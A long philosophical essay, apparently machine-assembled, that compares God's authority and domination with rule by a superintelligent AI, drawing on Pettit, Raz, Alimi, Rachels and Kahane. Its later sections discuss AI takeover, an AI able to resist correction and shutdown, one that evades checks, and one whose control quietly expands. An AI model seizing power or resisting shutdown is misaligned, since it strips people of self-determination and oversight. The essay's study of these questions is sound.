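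Not every reader of Exodus thinks the people consented freely. One rabbi in the Talmud says God held the mountain over their heads. God also destroyed Sodom, whose inhabitants had made no covenant with him. Swan could reply as he does about Genesis 9, where God says he will demand an accounting for every human life taken. Swan says of that passage that everyone already has reason not to kill. This explains why the killers did wrong, but not what entitles God to punish them.

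People could in principle make a covenant with an AI. The residents of the town could read its terms, argue about them and vote to accept. A takeover like the one in joec's story involves no such agreement. A handover might come closer to a covenant, but if 7,000 residents vote for it and 3,000 vote against, the 3,000 have not accepted the terms, and neither have children born later.

If each generation has to accept the covenant again, the AI could hold a new vote every seven years. If it stayed in charge whatever the result, the vote would give it no authority over the people who voted no. If it stepped down when it lost, the residents would keep their self-determination and so would not be disempowered. So a covenant like Swan's cannot justify permanent AI rule over people not yet born.

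### Gratitude, love and God's choices

People who believe that God gave them everything they have may feel that they owe him at least their obedience. Murphy counts gratitude as a reason to submit to God, but denies that it puts anyone under God's authority before they submit. In an example that Hadsell takes from him, a woman saves a friend's life, and the friend perhaps ought to give her his baseball card collection. He would be ungrateful to keep the cards, but owing her gratitude does not make them hers.

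Pruss shows that arguments of this form contain a fallacy. A surgeon ought to remove a tumour, and if she removes it, she ought to stitch up the wound. If she never operates, she has failed her patient, but leaving him without stitches is not a further fault. Similarly, even if everyone ought to be grateful to God, and grateful people ought to obey him, it does not follow that ungrateful people ought to obey him.

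Dodsworth doubts that gratitude calls for obedience. When he helps an overwhelmed friend move house, her thanks are enough, and he does not want her to feel indebted. The man whose cancer the caring AI ruler caught early could thank it, if thanking a machine makes sense, and still vote against it if he got the chance. Under the indifferent ruler he has nothing to be thankful for, just as a robber who takes a traveller's money and spares his life has not done him a favour.

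Pruss thinks that love gives God authority, though gratitude does not, because obedience is part of loving God rather than a separate duty. To love someone, he argues, is to treat that person's reasons as reasons for oneself. If a friend becomes a vegetarian on principle, his decision gives his host a reason to cook without meat. Pruss holds that the greater a person's dignity, the more weight that person's goals carry. God has the greatest dignity, and he has already taken everyone else's goals into account. Anyone who loves God at least as much as himself should therefore give way to what God wants of him, and since everyone ought to love God, everyone ought to obey him. Dodsworth claims more modestly that a Christian who already loves God would betray that love by refusing to submit.

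Of all the religious grounds for God's authority, Pruss's could most easily apply to an AI. He thinks it partly vindicates Aquinas's view that people owe obedience even to the lowest of the good angels, who are superior creatures. The argument depends on dignity, though, and nothing in it suggests that a being gains dignity by becoming more intelligent, so a believer might still wonder whether people would owe obedience to a benevolent superintelligence. Pruss also thinks that a person's duties to her family could outweigh an angel's wishes. And the caring AI ruler is supposed to want what is good for people, so its goals would matter because the people matter, whatever dignity it had.

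The philosopher John Hare gives God's choices an even larger role. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Chapter 2, "What is a Divine Command?"*, a summary of part of his book, Hare thinks God's choices create reasons. He denies that God merely sees people's reasons more clearly than they do and passes them on. On this view, when God puts a woman next to someone he wants her to help, he is preparing her for a command to pay special attention to that person. Hare thinks God has this authority over everyone, whether or not they acknowledge it. Against Murphy, he argues that Jews, Christians and Muslims have traditionally believed that God may judge people who never submitted to him.

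Hare admits his account is circular. On this account, God has authority because his commands give people the reasons they ought to have, and they ought to have those reasons because his commands have authority. Hare considers the circle harmless because the justification ends in the principle that God is to be loved and therefore obeyed, which he thinks needs no support. Moral Apologetics traces this principle to the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus, who held that people can see its truth just by knowing that God is the supreme good. Hadsell agrees with critics that Hare never explains why people have a duty to love what is good. Without an explanation, the principle will persuade few people who don't already accept it.

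The caring AI ruler could imitate part of this. It could house a lonely widower next door to a retired nurse, giving her a reason to look in on him, but she would have the same reason if a letting agent had put him there. However much people admired the AI, they could hardly call it the supreme good. A believer who did would be committing idolatry, which means giving a created thing the trust, worship or obedience that belongs only to God.

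### Knowing better and being in charge

A secular defender of AI rule could start from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception of authority. In his view, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on law and generative AI, reads Raz as saying that the authority of parents, governments and experts has the same basic structure.

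An AI could fit this structure too. Suppose a man with diabetes wants to keep his sight. If he controls his blood sugar better by following the AI's instructions than by using his own judgement, the AI has authority over him in that matter. He need not have agreed to this or understand how the AI calculates his doses. Raz also thinks that a valid command gives people a reason to disregard some of the considerations against obeying it, so the man should not reconsider whether to follow the instructions each time he sees a cake.

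Krook's AI seems to qualify easily for authority under Raz's service conception, since its choices work out better than people's own. Raz would have resisted this conclusion because he limited the conception to matters in which getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Many people would say that choosing whom to marry is not one of them.

Under Raz's conception, people do not have to follow an authority's reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that they may lose this ability when the ruler is far more intelligent than they are. The diabetic can test his own blood, but nobody in the town could tell whether the AI's plan for the next fifty years was the best one available. A good record on easy questions is some evidence about hard ones, but an indifferent ruler that needed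 the residents' cooperation would also make sure it had a good record.

Rost tests an imagined superintelligence with limited governing powers against six conditions, such as whether people can hold it accountable and whether they can correct it. It fails four. He thinks better institutions might fix two of these failures, but could not give citizens reasons they can follow for its decisions, or free them from its domination.

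Hadsell's example of a personal trainer raises a more basic doubt about Raz. Suppose a man would transform his life by doing everything a trainer told him to do. He would be wise to sign up, but until he does, the trainer cannot order him to do push-ups. Hadsell uses the example against the idea that God has authority because obeying him is good for people, and it works equally well against Raz's service conception. A follower of Raz could answer that people should decide for themselves whether to exercise, but that answer would also protect much of what the town council does.

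The political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the belief that knowing better entitles someone to rule. The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians gives the example of a dietitian who may not impose a diet on her brother- or sister-in-law, even though she knows better what that person should eat.

Estlund argues against epistocracy, which Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* defines as rule by those who know best. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the usual argument for it: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and people who know the answers should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers or that only a few people know them. Estlund considers these replies inconclusive and instead denies that knowing the answers is enough to justify ruling. He argues that nobody may hold power over others without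 a justification that all qualified (roughly, all reasonable) points of view could accept. This objection does not depend on power corrupting those who hold it, so it applies even to the caring AI ruler, which is incorruptible.

Estlund's objection could apply to an AI even if people who cannot agree on which humans are wise all agreed that the AI knows more than any human. They could agree that it knows more about tumours and rivers but disagree about whether it should decide how to weigh safety against freedom. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by an AI, but rejects AI rule because it would leave people as a group too little opportunity for moral achievement. For example, if the caring AI ruler ended poverty in the town, the residents would lose the chance to end it themselves.

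Lippert-Rasmussen points out that the available options can depend on who chooses, and that a mediocre choice from a better set may be better than the best choice from a worse one. The caring AI ruler could give the town an excellent library, but not one that the residents had argued over for two years and finally built on their own authority.

One can also raise Estlund's objection against God's authority, and Murphy in effect does so. Believers can answer that God is more than an expert, because he made them or because they have promised to serve him. Neither answer would apply to an AI that had taken power. The table compares the three rulers on each ground for authority.

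| Proposed ground | God | Caring AI ruler | Indifferent AI ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Total, but gives no right to command | Irresistible, but gives no right to command | Irresistible, but gives no right to command |
| Superior knowledge | Perfect, so people can always trust his word | Great but fallible, so people should usually take its advice | Great, but people have no reason to trust it |
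| Parenthood | Applies, though perhaps not to adults | Does not apply, because people made the AI | Does not apply |
| Submission or covenant | Covers people who accept | Covers people who freely accept, for as long as they do | Does not apply |
| Gratitude | At most a reason to submit | A reason for thanks | Does not apply |
| Love of the supreme good | Applies, if Hare is right | Does not apply | Does not apply |
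| Service to people's own reasons | Applies | Applies where people can judge its record and need not decide for themselves | Does not apply |

### What people lose if their ruler has no authority

People can do well under a ruler who has no right to rule them. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against his will wrongs him, even if the operation saves his life and he is later glad to be alive. Someone who cares only about how people fare could therefore say that the caring AI ruler wrongs the residents but hardly lowers *v*, the value of their future.

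Authority matters more to believers who mainly obey God than to those who mainly trust him. To earn some trust of the kind that comforted Calvin, an AI would need to be reliable but would not need a right to command. But a woman who fasts because God commanded it is obeying him, and she would think it pointless, or worse, to fast because a machine told her to.

She may trust God as well as obey him. If she is content under God only because he looks after her, step 3 could still be true for her even though the AI has no authority. But if part of her contentment comes from serving someone who has a right to her service, the caring AI ruler cannot give her that part.

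## Whether rule by a perfectly good power is still domination

The residents of the town under the caring AI ruler are healthy and comfortable, and on most days nobody overrules them. Many political philosophers would still call them unfree, because the AI could overrule them whenever it chose and they could not stop it. Being subject to such a power is usually called domination, whether or not the power is used. God, as most believers describe him, also has a power that nobody can check. If domination is bad even when the ruler is kind, believers may be wrong to think that they lose nothing by living under God. If believers are right, a kind AI might dominate people without harming them.

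### The slave with a kind master

The philosophers who have worked most on domination call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains that a Roman slave lived under a *dominus*, or master, and that Roman republicans thought him unfree even if the master was kind. A kind master might let his slave marry, keep his wages and spend his evenings as he likes. The slave may then live better than many free men, but he does all this by permission, which the master could withdraw at any time.

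Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century historian of ideas, compared freedom to having open doors, including doors you don't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them. His modern examples of doorkeepers include a husband whose country gives him legal powers over his wife and an employer who can dismiss staff at will.

Berlin also argued that if freedom meant only being able to do what you want, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. By the same reasoning, believers' contentment under God's rule does not prove that they are free.

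*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's 1996 definition of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference includes blocking an option, attaching a penalty to it and lying about it. The AI in joec's story meets all of these conditions, since it can make anyone unconscious and nobody can stop it.

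Pettit also describes ways of recognising domination. The weaker party cannot effectively contest what the stronger one does, and anyone who looks closely can see which of them is in charge. Under what he calls the eyeball test, free people can look one another in the eye without either's power giving the other good reason for fear or deference.

Domination is usually common knowledge, but it doesn't have to be. Pettit (2026) points out in *Domination and Subordination* that people may learn only afterwards that somebody had power over them, though whoever has the power must know about it. An AI that knew it could overrule the town council would dominate the town even if it had never told anyone.

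Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit answers in that paper, thinks people object mainly to ranking below somebody else rather than to power itself, and that only one human being can rank below another in the relevant sense. On this view the residents could not be inferior to the AI, any more than they could be inferior to a company. Pettit replies with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If inferiority were the only problem, it would be enough for Torvald to wish her well and regret his power, but Pettit thinks Nora needs a different law. His account also seems to fit the town better, since the residents have no way to stop the AI if it goes wrong.

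### Job's complaint

The philosopher Toni Alimi argues that God dominates everyone, and finds this complaint already in the Book of Job. God tests the goodness of Job, a prosperous and good man, by allowing Satan to kill Job's ten children, destroy his property and cover him in sores. Job's friends assume that God is punishing him for something. Job answers that he has had no chance to defend himself, and that he could not do so anyway because his accuser is also his judge.

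Human courts separate the roles of prosecutor and judge because someone who held both could convict anyone. Job might be able to flee or fight a corrupt human court, but he cannot flee or fight God, and no higher court can hear his appeal.

On Alimi's reading, God's goodness may make things worse for Job. A pious man cannot in good conscience accuse a perfectly good God of injustice, so he loses even the comfort of protest. Nobody looks innocent compared with God, and if complaining is itself a kind of rebellion, Job is no longer innocent once he complains.

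Near the end of the Book of Job, however, God tells the friends that Job has spoken rightly about him and they have not. *Job and the Bible's Theo-Political Divide* (2018) treats Job as a model of the believer who confronts God's judgement and the friends as models of surrender. Alimi allows that God may permit such protests but denies that they change the relationship; Job, like Abraham, can object but cannot stop God from acting.

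From this Alimi builds an argument directed at classical theists: God's relationship with human beings is one of domination, and relationships of domination are unjust, so God's relationship with human beings is unjust.

God seems to meet Pettit's conditions for domination easily. He can interfere with anyone, nobody can punish him for it, and only his own will determines whether he does. Believers often describe the relationship as slavery. The names Abdullah, Obadiah and Theodoulos mean "slave of God" in Arabic, Hebrew and Greek. Augustine, the most influential theologian of the early Western church, pictured the whole human race crying out for mercy under God's whip, a position in which people could hardly look him in the eye.

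Slaves in Haiti overthrew their masters, and tens of thousands in the United States fled north. No one can overthrow God or go anywhere he is not. Alimi therefore thinks God's domination is more complete than any slaveholder's, and that it would exist even if nobody had ever suffered.

As for the second premise, theorists disagree about what makes domination unjust, but they agree that it is and that slavery is the clearest case. Alimi presents the argument as a problem for believers to take seriously and does not claim that it refutes their belief.

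### Children, rats and Morlocks

Many believers would rather call themselves God's children than his slaves. Young children cannot resist their parents either, and they are better off for it. Alimi replies with a story set in the American South before the Civil War. A man finds an abandoned black child in the woods and takes her home as a slave. He feeds her and treats her gently. If he freed her, a crueller master might seize her, so this may be the best life she can hope for. She benefits greatly, but he still treats her unjustly by keeping her as a slave.

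Most parents do not seem to treat their children unjustly, though. Alimi thinks this is because laws and institutions limit what parents can do. Without those limits, a child may end up like Celie in Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*, whose stepfather rapes her and then sells her into marriage. No law can limit God, so the comparison with parents, which Hadsell uses to justify God's right to command, does not remove the problem. Alimi concludes that creating human beings was at best a moral tragedy, because even if God was right to create them, doing so brought an unjust relationship into the world.

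A believer might say instead that God is too far above people for the ordinary rules to apply. Scientists give rats diseases and electric shocks, and many people accept this because they consider rats lesser creatures. God is further above humans than humans are above rats. Alimi answers by imagining two species a million years from now, adapted from H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. The Eloi are beautiful, intelligent and noble, while the Morlocks are ugly, stupid and vicious but can still tell when someone mistreats them. Alimi thinks it would be wrong for the Eloi to enslave the Morlocks. If so, an AI's far greater intelligence would not entitle it to dominate humans either.

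A believer could also argue that because God is perfectly just, his relationship with people must be just, so if he dominates them, domination is not always unjust. Alimi warns that anyone who argues this way must also give up the claim that domination alone makes slavery unjust. That may be easier to accept than it sounds. Pettit himself quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that several things make it wrong, any of which would be enough. A believer could condemn even the gentlest slaveholder for claiming to own someone who does not belong to him, and still think that God wrongs nobody.

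### Whether God's goodness removes the danger

A better answer for believers is that God is unlike a kind master, who could lose his temper, or die and leave his slaves to a cruel heir. Kraay's *Divine Freedom* describes an influential conception of God as *essentially* perfectly good, meaning that God could not exist without being perfectly good, just as a triangle could not exist without three sides. If domination is wrong because it exposes people to abuse, and God cannot abuse anyone, there seems to be no remaining objection to God's rule.

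Alimi grants that God is perfectly good but denies that this protects any particular person. Imagine a family in a place without law. A young girl and her weaker brother both want something scarce that they cannot share, and she grabs it. Their father takes it from her and gives it to him. He loves her, but he has acted against her interests and she could not prevent it. God might do the same on a larger scale. Theologians often say that he permits suffering for greater goods, or that humans cannot know his reasons. The more firmly someone believes this, the less she can count on God to spare her. The Letter of James tells Christians planning a year's business to add "If the Lord wishes".

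The story of the two children does not fully support Alimi's argument, because the girl loses something she wanted but her father does not wrong her. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for governments. Every law disappoints somebody, but the losers in a free society can put their disappointment down to bad luck because they have reason to think nobody rigged the system against them. People who suffer under a perfectly good God could say something similar, since he never acts out of malice or indifference. But Pettit thinks citizens can take this view only because they share control over the government, and nobody shares control with God.

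Pettit distinguishes how likely a powerful agent is to do harm from the worry that it *could* do harm if it wanted to, which remains however small the likelihood. He does not discuss God, but the distinction shows where believers and their critics disagree. There is no chance that a perfectly good God will wrong someone, but whether he has the power to is harder to say. If he wanted to torment an innocent woman, nothing would stop him, but he cannot want to. Someone who thinks that having a power only means that you would succeed if you tried will say that God dominates her. Others can deny this if they think that nobody has the power to do what they could never will.

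Familiar cases of domination do not settle whether a perfectly good ruler dominates, because every human master could turn cruel. It seems reasonable for believers to say that domination is wrong because of that possibility, and that republicans had no reason to notice this while they were thinking only about kings and slaveholders. But someone who dislikes living at anyone's mercy, however safe they are, has not made a mistake in reasoning either.

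### Removing domination from theology

Other believers deny that God interferes with people at all. First Things' *Limited Sovereignty?* criticises theologians who assume that whatever God does, creatures do not do. It argues that this assumption turns God into a very powerful finite being who competes with creatures, rather than the one who gives them their power to act. Aquinas held a similar view. If it is correct, God does not meet Pettit's first condition, because he does not interfere with anyone. This answer works well for a farmer growing wheat, but it is harder to apply to Job, who had plans for his children. It cannot be used to defend rule by an AI, which would compete with people in just this way.

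Reformed Christians, the heirs of Calvin, have a particular reason to worry about domination because they believe God controls everything. In *The Covenanting God*, Henreckson (2019) reports that theologians, historians and political theorists have described the God of early Reformed theology as an all-powerful, unaccountable leviathan who makes covenants on a whim. The historian John Neville Figgis compared this God to the absolute ruler in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*. But according to *Reformed Theology and the Politics of Divine Authority* (2025), a conference paper, the Reformed tradition also contains a strand mainly concerned with getting rid of domination. The paper treats domination as a problem throughout Reformed theology, partly because people who picture God as a domineering ruler may come to approve of domineering politics.

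Alimi ends by suggesting that God might give human beings a real power to block what he does, much as parents accept limits on their power when they live under a country's laws. A theologian who developed this idea would have to explain who has the power, how they use it and what happens when they succeed, preferably without making God less powerful.

The story of the Oven of Akhnai comes close to giving people a check on God's power, since the rabbis overrule a voice from heaven and God smiles. But they win only an argument about what the law means, and no majority of rabbis could have saved Job's children. If God could withdraw the rabbis' power whenever he liked, they would have it only by his permission, as a slave has free evenings only while his master allows them. If God promised never to withdraw it and could not break a promise, people would be safe, but they would again be relying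 on his essential goodness.

### A friendly AI in God's place

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has used Pettit's work to argue that nobody should want even a friendly superintelligence, because people would be its pets. Even a dog with a loving owner can roam the house only as long as the owner allows it. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) tests this argument by putting God in the AI's place and finds that every reason Sparrow gives still applies. God would also be a benevolent dictator whom nobody could overthrow or look in the eye as an equal. So anyone persuaded by Sparrow should also accept anti-theism, the view that it would be worse if God existed, which the philosopher Guy Kahane has examined at more length.

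Luck would rather give up the assumption that people should want to be completely free. Luck imagines a future in which humans use a friendly AI to become rich and decadent, then decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their comforts. Luck thinks it would be better if the AI could stop them, even though it would then dominate them. Luck calls the result optimal freedom, meaning as much freedom as people can have while something stands ready to interfere when interfering is right. But Luck doubts that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator.

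Someone can accept that an AI should intervene in Luck's future without accepting an AI that nobody could ever overrule. In another of Luck's cases, a father burns his child with a cigarette. People do want someone to be able to stop him, but police officers and courts can do that, and other people can check them. Luck's future needs a ruler without checks only because all of humanity has gone bad, leaving nobody fit to do the checking.

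Whether a machine can dominate anyone may depend on whether it counts as an agent. Hamilton describes an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that government by algorithm could leave people freer, because an algorithm has no will of its own and is never hungry, proud or in a bad mood. They concede that it may carry out its maker's will. Their argument is plausible for a program that decides who gets a bank loan. But Pettit counts as an agent any system that reliably achieves its goals in varied circumstances by tracking its surroundings. The caring AI ruler does this far better than the town council, and it can change its plans to get round anyone who resists, whether or not it has feelings.

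### Six conditions for a superintelligent government

If people could control a superintelligence, it would not dominate them. The system Rost imagines has several safeguards that the caring AI ruler lacks. It governs only one limited field, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Human institutions may suspend or dissolve it, and they must renew its mandate regularly. Rost also assumes that it sincerely tries to do its job. He compares the system with institutions that already know more than the people who oversee them.

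| Condition | How people manage now | What changes with a superintelligence | Rost's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Judges may consult a risk-scoring program, but it may not decide the sentence | Citizens could not follow its reasons even if they could see them | Needs new theory |
| Accountability | Legislators question central bankers, and politicians can replace them | Overseers cannot tell whether its answers are good | Depends on technical progress |
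| Corrigibility, or accepting correction and shutdown | Roman dictators served for six months at most | It could probably resist, and nobody has shown how to prevent this | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Courts, a parliament and member states check the European Commission | It could get round the checks | Needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity, or deciding things as locally as possible | National parliaments can object to European laws | It does almost everything better, so its field keeps growing | Better design might help |
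| Resilience | Governments added new layers of financial regulation after the crash of 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Better design might help |

In human institutions, one check can make up for the lack of another. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor and refuse to appoint another like him. Rost argues that these checks all fail if the overseers cannot judge for themselves how well the bank is doing.

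The Roman general Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, won his war in sixteen days and resigned at once. His neighbours expected him to resign, and refusing could have damaged his reputation. A superintelligence might also choose to step down, and Rost thinks it could have good reasons to, since trust makes governing easier. But people would then depend on its choice, which is what Pettit objects to.

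The limits on what the AI controls could also wear away without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a town council asks an AI to manage only the river, and it does this so well that the council gives it the bridges too. During an epidemic it takes over the hospital with the council's approval, and afterwards nobody wants it to stop running it.

Rost suggests that several AIs with different goals might check one another. This could prevent a single failure from ruining everything, but it would not give people control. They would have several masters instead of one, and their safety would depend on those masters continuing to disagree.

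Critics might say that Rost's conditions come from democratic theory, so any ruler far above its subjects is bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results, which suggests that the test is not rigged. But those institutions all consist of human beings, so their results do not show that the conditions are fair to nonhuman rulers. God would fail several of the conditions, since nobody can question him, correct him or shut him down. Believers can reply that people need these safeguards only against rulers who might go wrong.

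### Where God and an AI ruler differ

An AI might go wrong even if it began well. Its goodness would depend on its training, and different training would have given it other goals. Engineers could make a mistake that nobody notices for decades, or an update could change what the AI cares about. Luck observes that an AI might be as incapable of wanting to harm people as a decent adult is of wanting to torture a child. But brain injuries have made some decent adults cruel, and an AI might change in a similar way.

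Small risks add up under a permanent ruler. Suppose a caring AI ruler has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of permanently ceasing to care. The chance that it does so is nearly 10% within a century and about 63% within a thousand years. On average, it would care for people for about 632 of those thousand years. If life is worth 0.9 while the AI cares and 0.1 afterwards, on a scale where life under self-government is worth 1, the average value over the thousand years is about 0.6. These figures are invented. People who believe that God is essentially good don't have to make this calculation about him, because they believe he cannot stop being good.

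Believers accept a ruler they believe is good and cannot become otherwise, so their acceptance implies little about a ruler that could stop being good. This holds even if, as a sceptic may object, they have no better evidence of God's goodness than engineers would have of an AI's.

God's power also differs from an AI's because no human could have prevented it. Alimi compares three options for parents, who can have children and dominate them, have no children, or have children under laws that protect them. Alimi thinks nothing could protect people from God the way laws protect children, and people had no say in whether God created them. With AI, all three options are still open. People can build a ruler that nobody can check, build no such ruler, or build an AI adviser that the council can switch off. Rost gives reasons to doubt that the switch would keep working as the AI became more capable.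 If he is right, it is safer not to build an AI that capable, or not to give it power.

In Pettit's theory, it matters whether anyone chose an arrangement. Everyone has to live under some state, but Pettit denies that states dominate people merely by existing, because nobody deliberately created or maintains the worldwide system of states. By contrast, an AI government that people handed power to would have founders, and its residents and their children could ask why those founders gave away power that was not theirs alone.

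A believer can therefore accept God's unchecked power and refuse an AI's without contradicting herself, just as a woman can accept that she will die one day and still refuse to live in a house with dangerous wiring. This is a good reason not to set up such a ruler, but it does not affect *v*, the value of life under one. A child born in the town a century after the handover might be angrier because her great-grandparents could have refused, but that would not make her life worse.

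## Whether being ruled by God costs autonomy and independence

Believers can object to an AI ruler because it might go wrong, or because people could have refused to build it, and neither objection applies to God. Some philosophers object to subjection itself, because they think people lose something even under a perfectly good ruler whose rule nobody could have prevented. James Rachels thinks they lose moral autonomy, which means acting on one's own judgement of what is right. Guy Kahane thinks the loss is mainly one of independence. If either is right, believers have overlooked a loss that people might also suffer under an AI ruler.

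### Worship and conscience

In *God and Moral Autonomy*, a 1997 version of an argument he first published in 1971, Rachels compares worship to the investiture of an English prince. The prince accepts a role by kneeling before the queen and swearing loyalty, and a worshipper likewise accepts the role of God's child and servant. Rachels thinks this role includes obeying whatever God commands. He treats "God" as a title, like "king", and holds that anyone who gives a being this title grants it an unlimited claim on their obedience.

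Rachels also draws on a tradition, running from Plato to Kant, in which a moral agent acts on principles that she can approve on reflection. She may take advice, and she may even follow it blindly when she lacks the knowledge or time to judge for herself. But she cannot promise to follow someone's orders no matter what her conscience tells her. Rachels concludes that there is no God:

1. If any being is God, that being must be a fitting object of worship.
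2. No being could be a fitting object of worship, because worship requires people to stop being autonomous moral agents.
3. So no being is God.

Many believers would reply that a perfectly good God never commands anything wrong, so obeying him cannot conflict with doing right. Rachels answers that people must judge a being's commands to decide whether he is good, and must decide that he is good before they can recognise him as God. If a command seems wicked to them, they have good reason to deny that it came from God.

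*Religious Obedience and Moral Autonomy* (Quinn, 1975) argues that Rachels's argument is unsound, and Rachels's own answer helps to explain why. A worshipper can believe both that she must obey every genuine command of God and that no command she judges wrong is genuine, so she never has to act against her conscience. Quinn cites Kant's view of the story in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son. Kant thought Abraham could be certain that he ought not to kill a good son, but could not be certain that the voice was God's.

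Quinn's solution fits poorly with Genesis, where the voice *is* God's and God commends Abraham for being ready to obey. A believer who dismisses every command she disagrees with also cannot learn from God that she was mistaken. She could instead dismiss only commands that offend her firmest convictions, and let God correct her other ones. People treat doctors in much the same way. They accept orders about salt but would refuse an order to poison somebody.

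In another defence, the philosopher Frederick Choo (2022) accepted that worship requires unconditional obedience but denied that this destroys autonomy, since people defer to experts and officials all the time without losing it. Ruloff (2025), in *Moral Autonomy and Unconditional Submission to God*, replies that such deference is conditional. A patient can ask his doctor why he should stop smoking, and a convicted man can ask the judge to justify the sentence. But a worshipper who has submitted totally must set aside her own convictions and act at once.

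Ruloff's conclusion applies only if worship demands total submission, which is doubtful. Rachels calls Abraham's bargaining over Sodom out of keeping with his role, and notes that Abraham apologised for it, calling himself dust and ashes. But Abraham kept bargaining after he apologised, and God kept answering. Job demanded reasons, and the rabbis in the story of the oven overruled a voice from heaven. Jews do not usually conclude that these people had stopped worshipping God. If worship leaves room for questions and protest, Rachels's second premise is false, though his argument still counts against believers who think faith means never questioning God.

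Rachels says it makes no difference whether the orders come from God, the law or the customs of one's society, so his objection also applies to a vow to obey an AI whatever it orders. It does not apply to the diabetic who leaves his doses to an AI that is better at setting them. But people who let Krook's AI decide how they vote would give up moral decisions they are able to make.

The caring AI ruler does not need anyone to vow total submission. If the town council votes to keep an unsafe bandstand open and the AI closes it, the councillors can still believe they were right, say so in public and vote the same way next year. They have lost control of the bandstand but kept their moral autonomy. Worshippers who submitted totally to God would give up their own judgement, but they would keep practical control over most such decisions because God rarely intervenes to overrule them.

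Quinn's defence would not work for an AI. His believer can trust God's genuine commands completely, because a being who commanded something wrong would not be God. An AI could order something wicked and still be the same AI, so people would have to judge its orders case by case.

### Not wanting there to be a God

The philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, wrote in 1997 that he hoped he was right that there is no God, because "I don't want the universe to be like that." He sets aside complaints about the doctrines and political influence of churches, and admits he is uneasy that some of the most intelligent people he knows are believers. Azadegan quotes the passage at length in *Antitheism and Gratuitous Evil*.

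Kahane (2011), in *Should We Want God to Exist?*, develops Nagel's remark into a position he calls anti-theism. He argues that some losses follow logically from the existence of any God, however good.

Privacy is the simplest case. If God knows everything, he knows everyone's thoughts and cannot avoid knowing them. *If There is a Hole it is Not God-Shaped* (Kahane, 2018) retells a story about Jean-Paul Sartre, who was playing with matches in a bathroom as a child when he felt God watching him and was outraged at the "indiscretion". God would even know people's minds better than they do, because much of their thinking is unconscious.

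If God existed, nobody could fully understand the world, because it would depend on an infinite mind that humans cannot grasp. In *Completing the complete understanding argument*, Lougheed defends the claim that this makes the world worse in one respect. He adds that understanding comes in degrees and that God could still tell people what they need to know about spiritual matters.

Complete independence would be impossible because God made people, keeps them in existence and presumably has a purpose for them. A woman could ignore God's plan for her life, but the plan would still exist. She also could not be the moral equal of everyone else, because God's moral status would be far above hers. Kahane compares her position to that of a young child who never grows up. He thinks the Catholic writer Peter Kreeft is accurate in describing heaven as a "gift of eternal childhood", and that this is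 a good reason not to want heaven.

These losses might be small compared with the benefits of God's existence. Philosophers therefore distinguish narrow anti-theism, which says that God's existence would make things worse in some respects, from wide anti-theism, which says that it would make things worse overall. They also distinguish an impersonal version, about the value of the whole world, from a personal one, about the lives of particular people. Kahane conceded in 2011 that God's existence would probably make the world better overall. But a person can accept this and still think that God's existence would make her own life worse.

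Kahane later added that most of the benefits people hope to get from God, such as an afterlife and justice for everyone, do not require God. A very powerful, knowledgeable and kind being could supply them, and perhaps an impersonal law like karma could too. In his view, the best imaginable worlds would have these benefits and no ruler.

A caring AI ruler is also powerful, knowledgeable and kind, so it could provide some of the same benefits. Anyone who follows Kahane's reasoning should still prefer to have the AI's medicine without being ruled by it.

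### The Meaningful Life Argument

Some people organise their whole lives around independence. Kahane suggested that God's existence could take the meaning out of such a life, and that this gives the person a good reason to prefer that there be no God. Penner (2015), in *Personal Anti-Theism and the Meaningful Life Argument*, turned the suggestion into premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. If God's existence would keep a person from goods that she thinks a meaningful life requires, it would keep her from what she thinks is a meaningful life.
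2. If it would keep her from what she thinks is a meaningful life, it is rational for her to prefer that God not exist.
3. God's existence would keep her from some of those goods.
4. So it is rational for her to prefer that God not exist.

The philosopher Klaas Kraay objects to the second premise. He imagines a case in which God's existence would make a mother's life meaningless but give her children eternal happiness. It seems selfish of her to wish that God did not exist. Penner answers that if her children's happiness gives her life meaning, then her life is not meaningless. If it does not, one can doubt that a perfectly good God would make her children happy in a way that made her life meaningless. The second half of this answer depends on God's goodness and power, but an AI ruler might face such a choice, for example if it could cure the children only by taking over the hospital that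 their mother had spent her life building.

Penner rejects the argument anyway, for two reasons. First, people often misjudge what will make their lives meaningful. A man may spend thirty years pursuing wealth, get it and find that it was not what he wanted. He may be equally wrong about independence, so his preference for it is consistent with his beliefs but tells us little about what he would actually lose. Second, God rules out only the complete forms of these goods. Under God a woman can still leave home, earn her living, keep secrets from her neighbours and spend a week alone, and it is not obvious that she needs more.

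*Anti-Theism and the Objective Meaningful Life Argument* (Lougheed 2017) repaired the argument by basing it on goods that make a life meaningful whatever the person thinks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism*, a critic of this version would have to deny that goods like independence and privacy can contribute to a meaningful life, which few people want to do. Penner replied to Lougheed in 2018. Penner's earlier point about degrees also applies to the repaired argument, because a meaningful life may well require independence without requiring *complete* independence.

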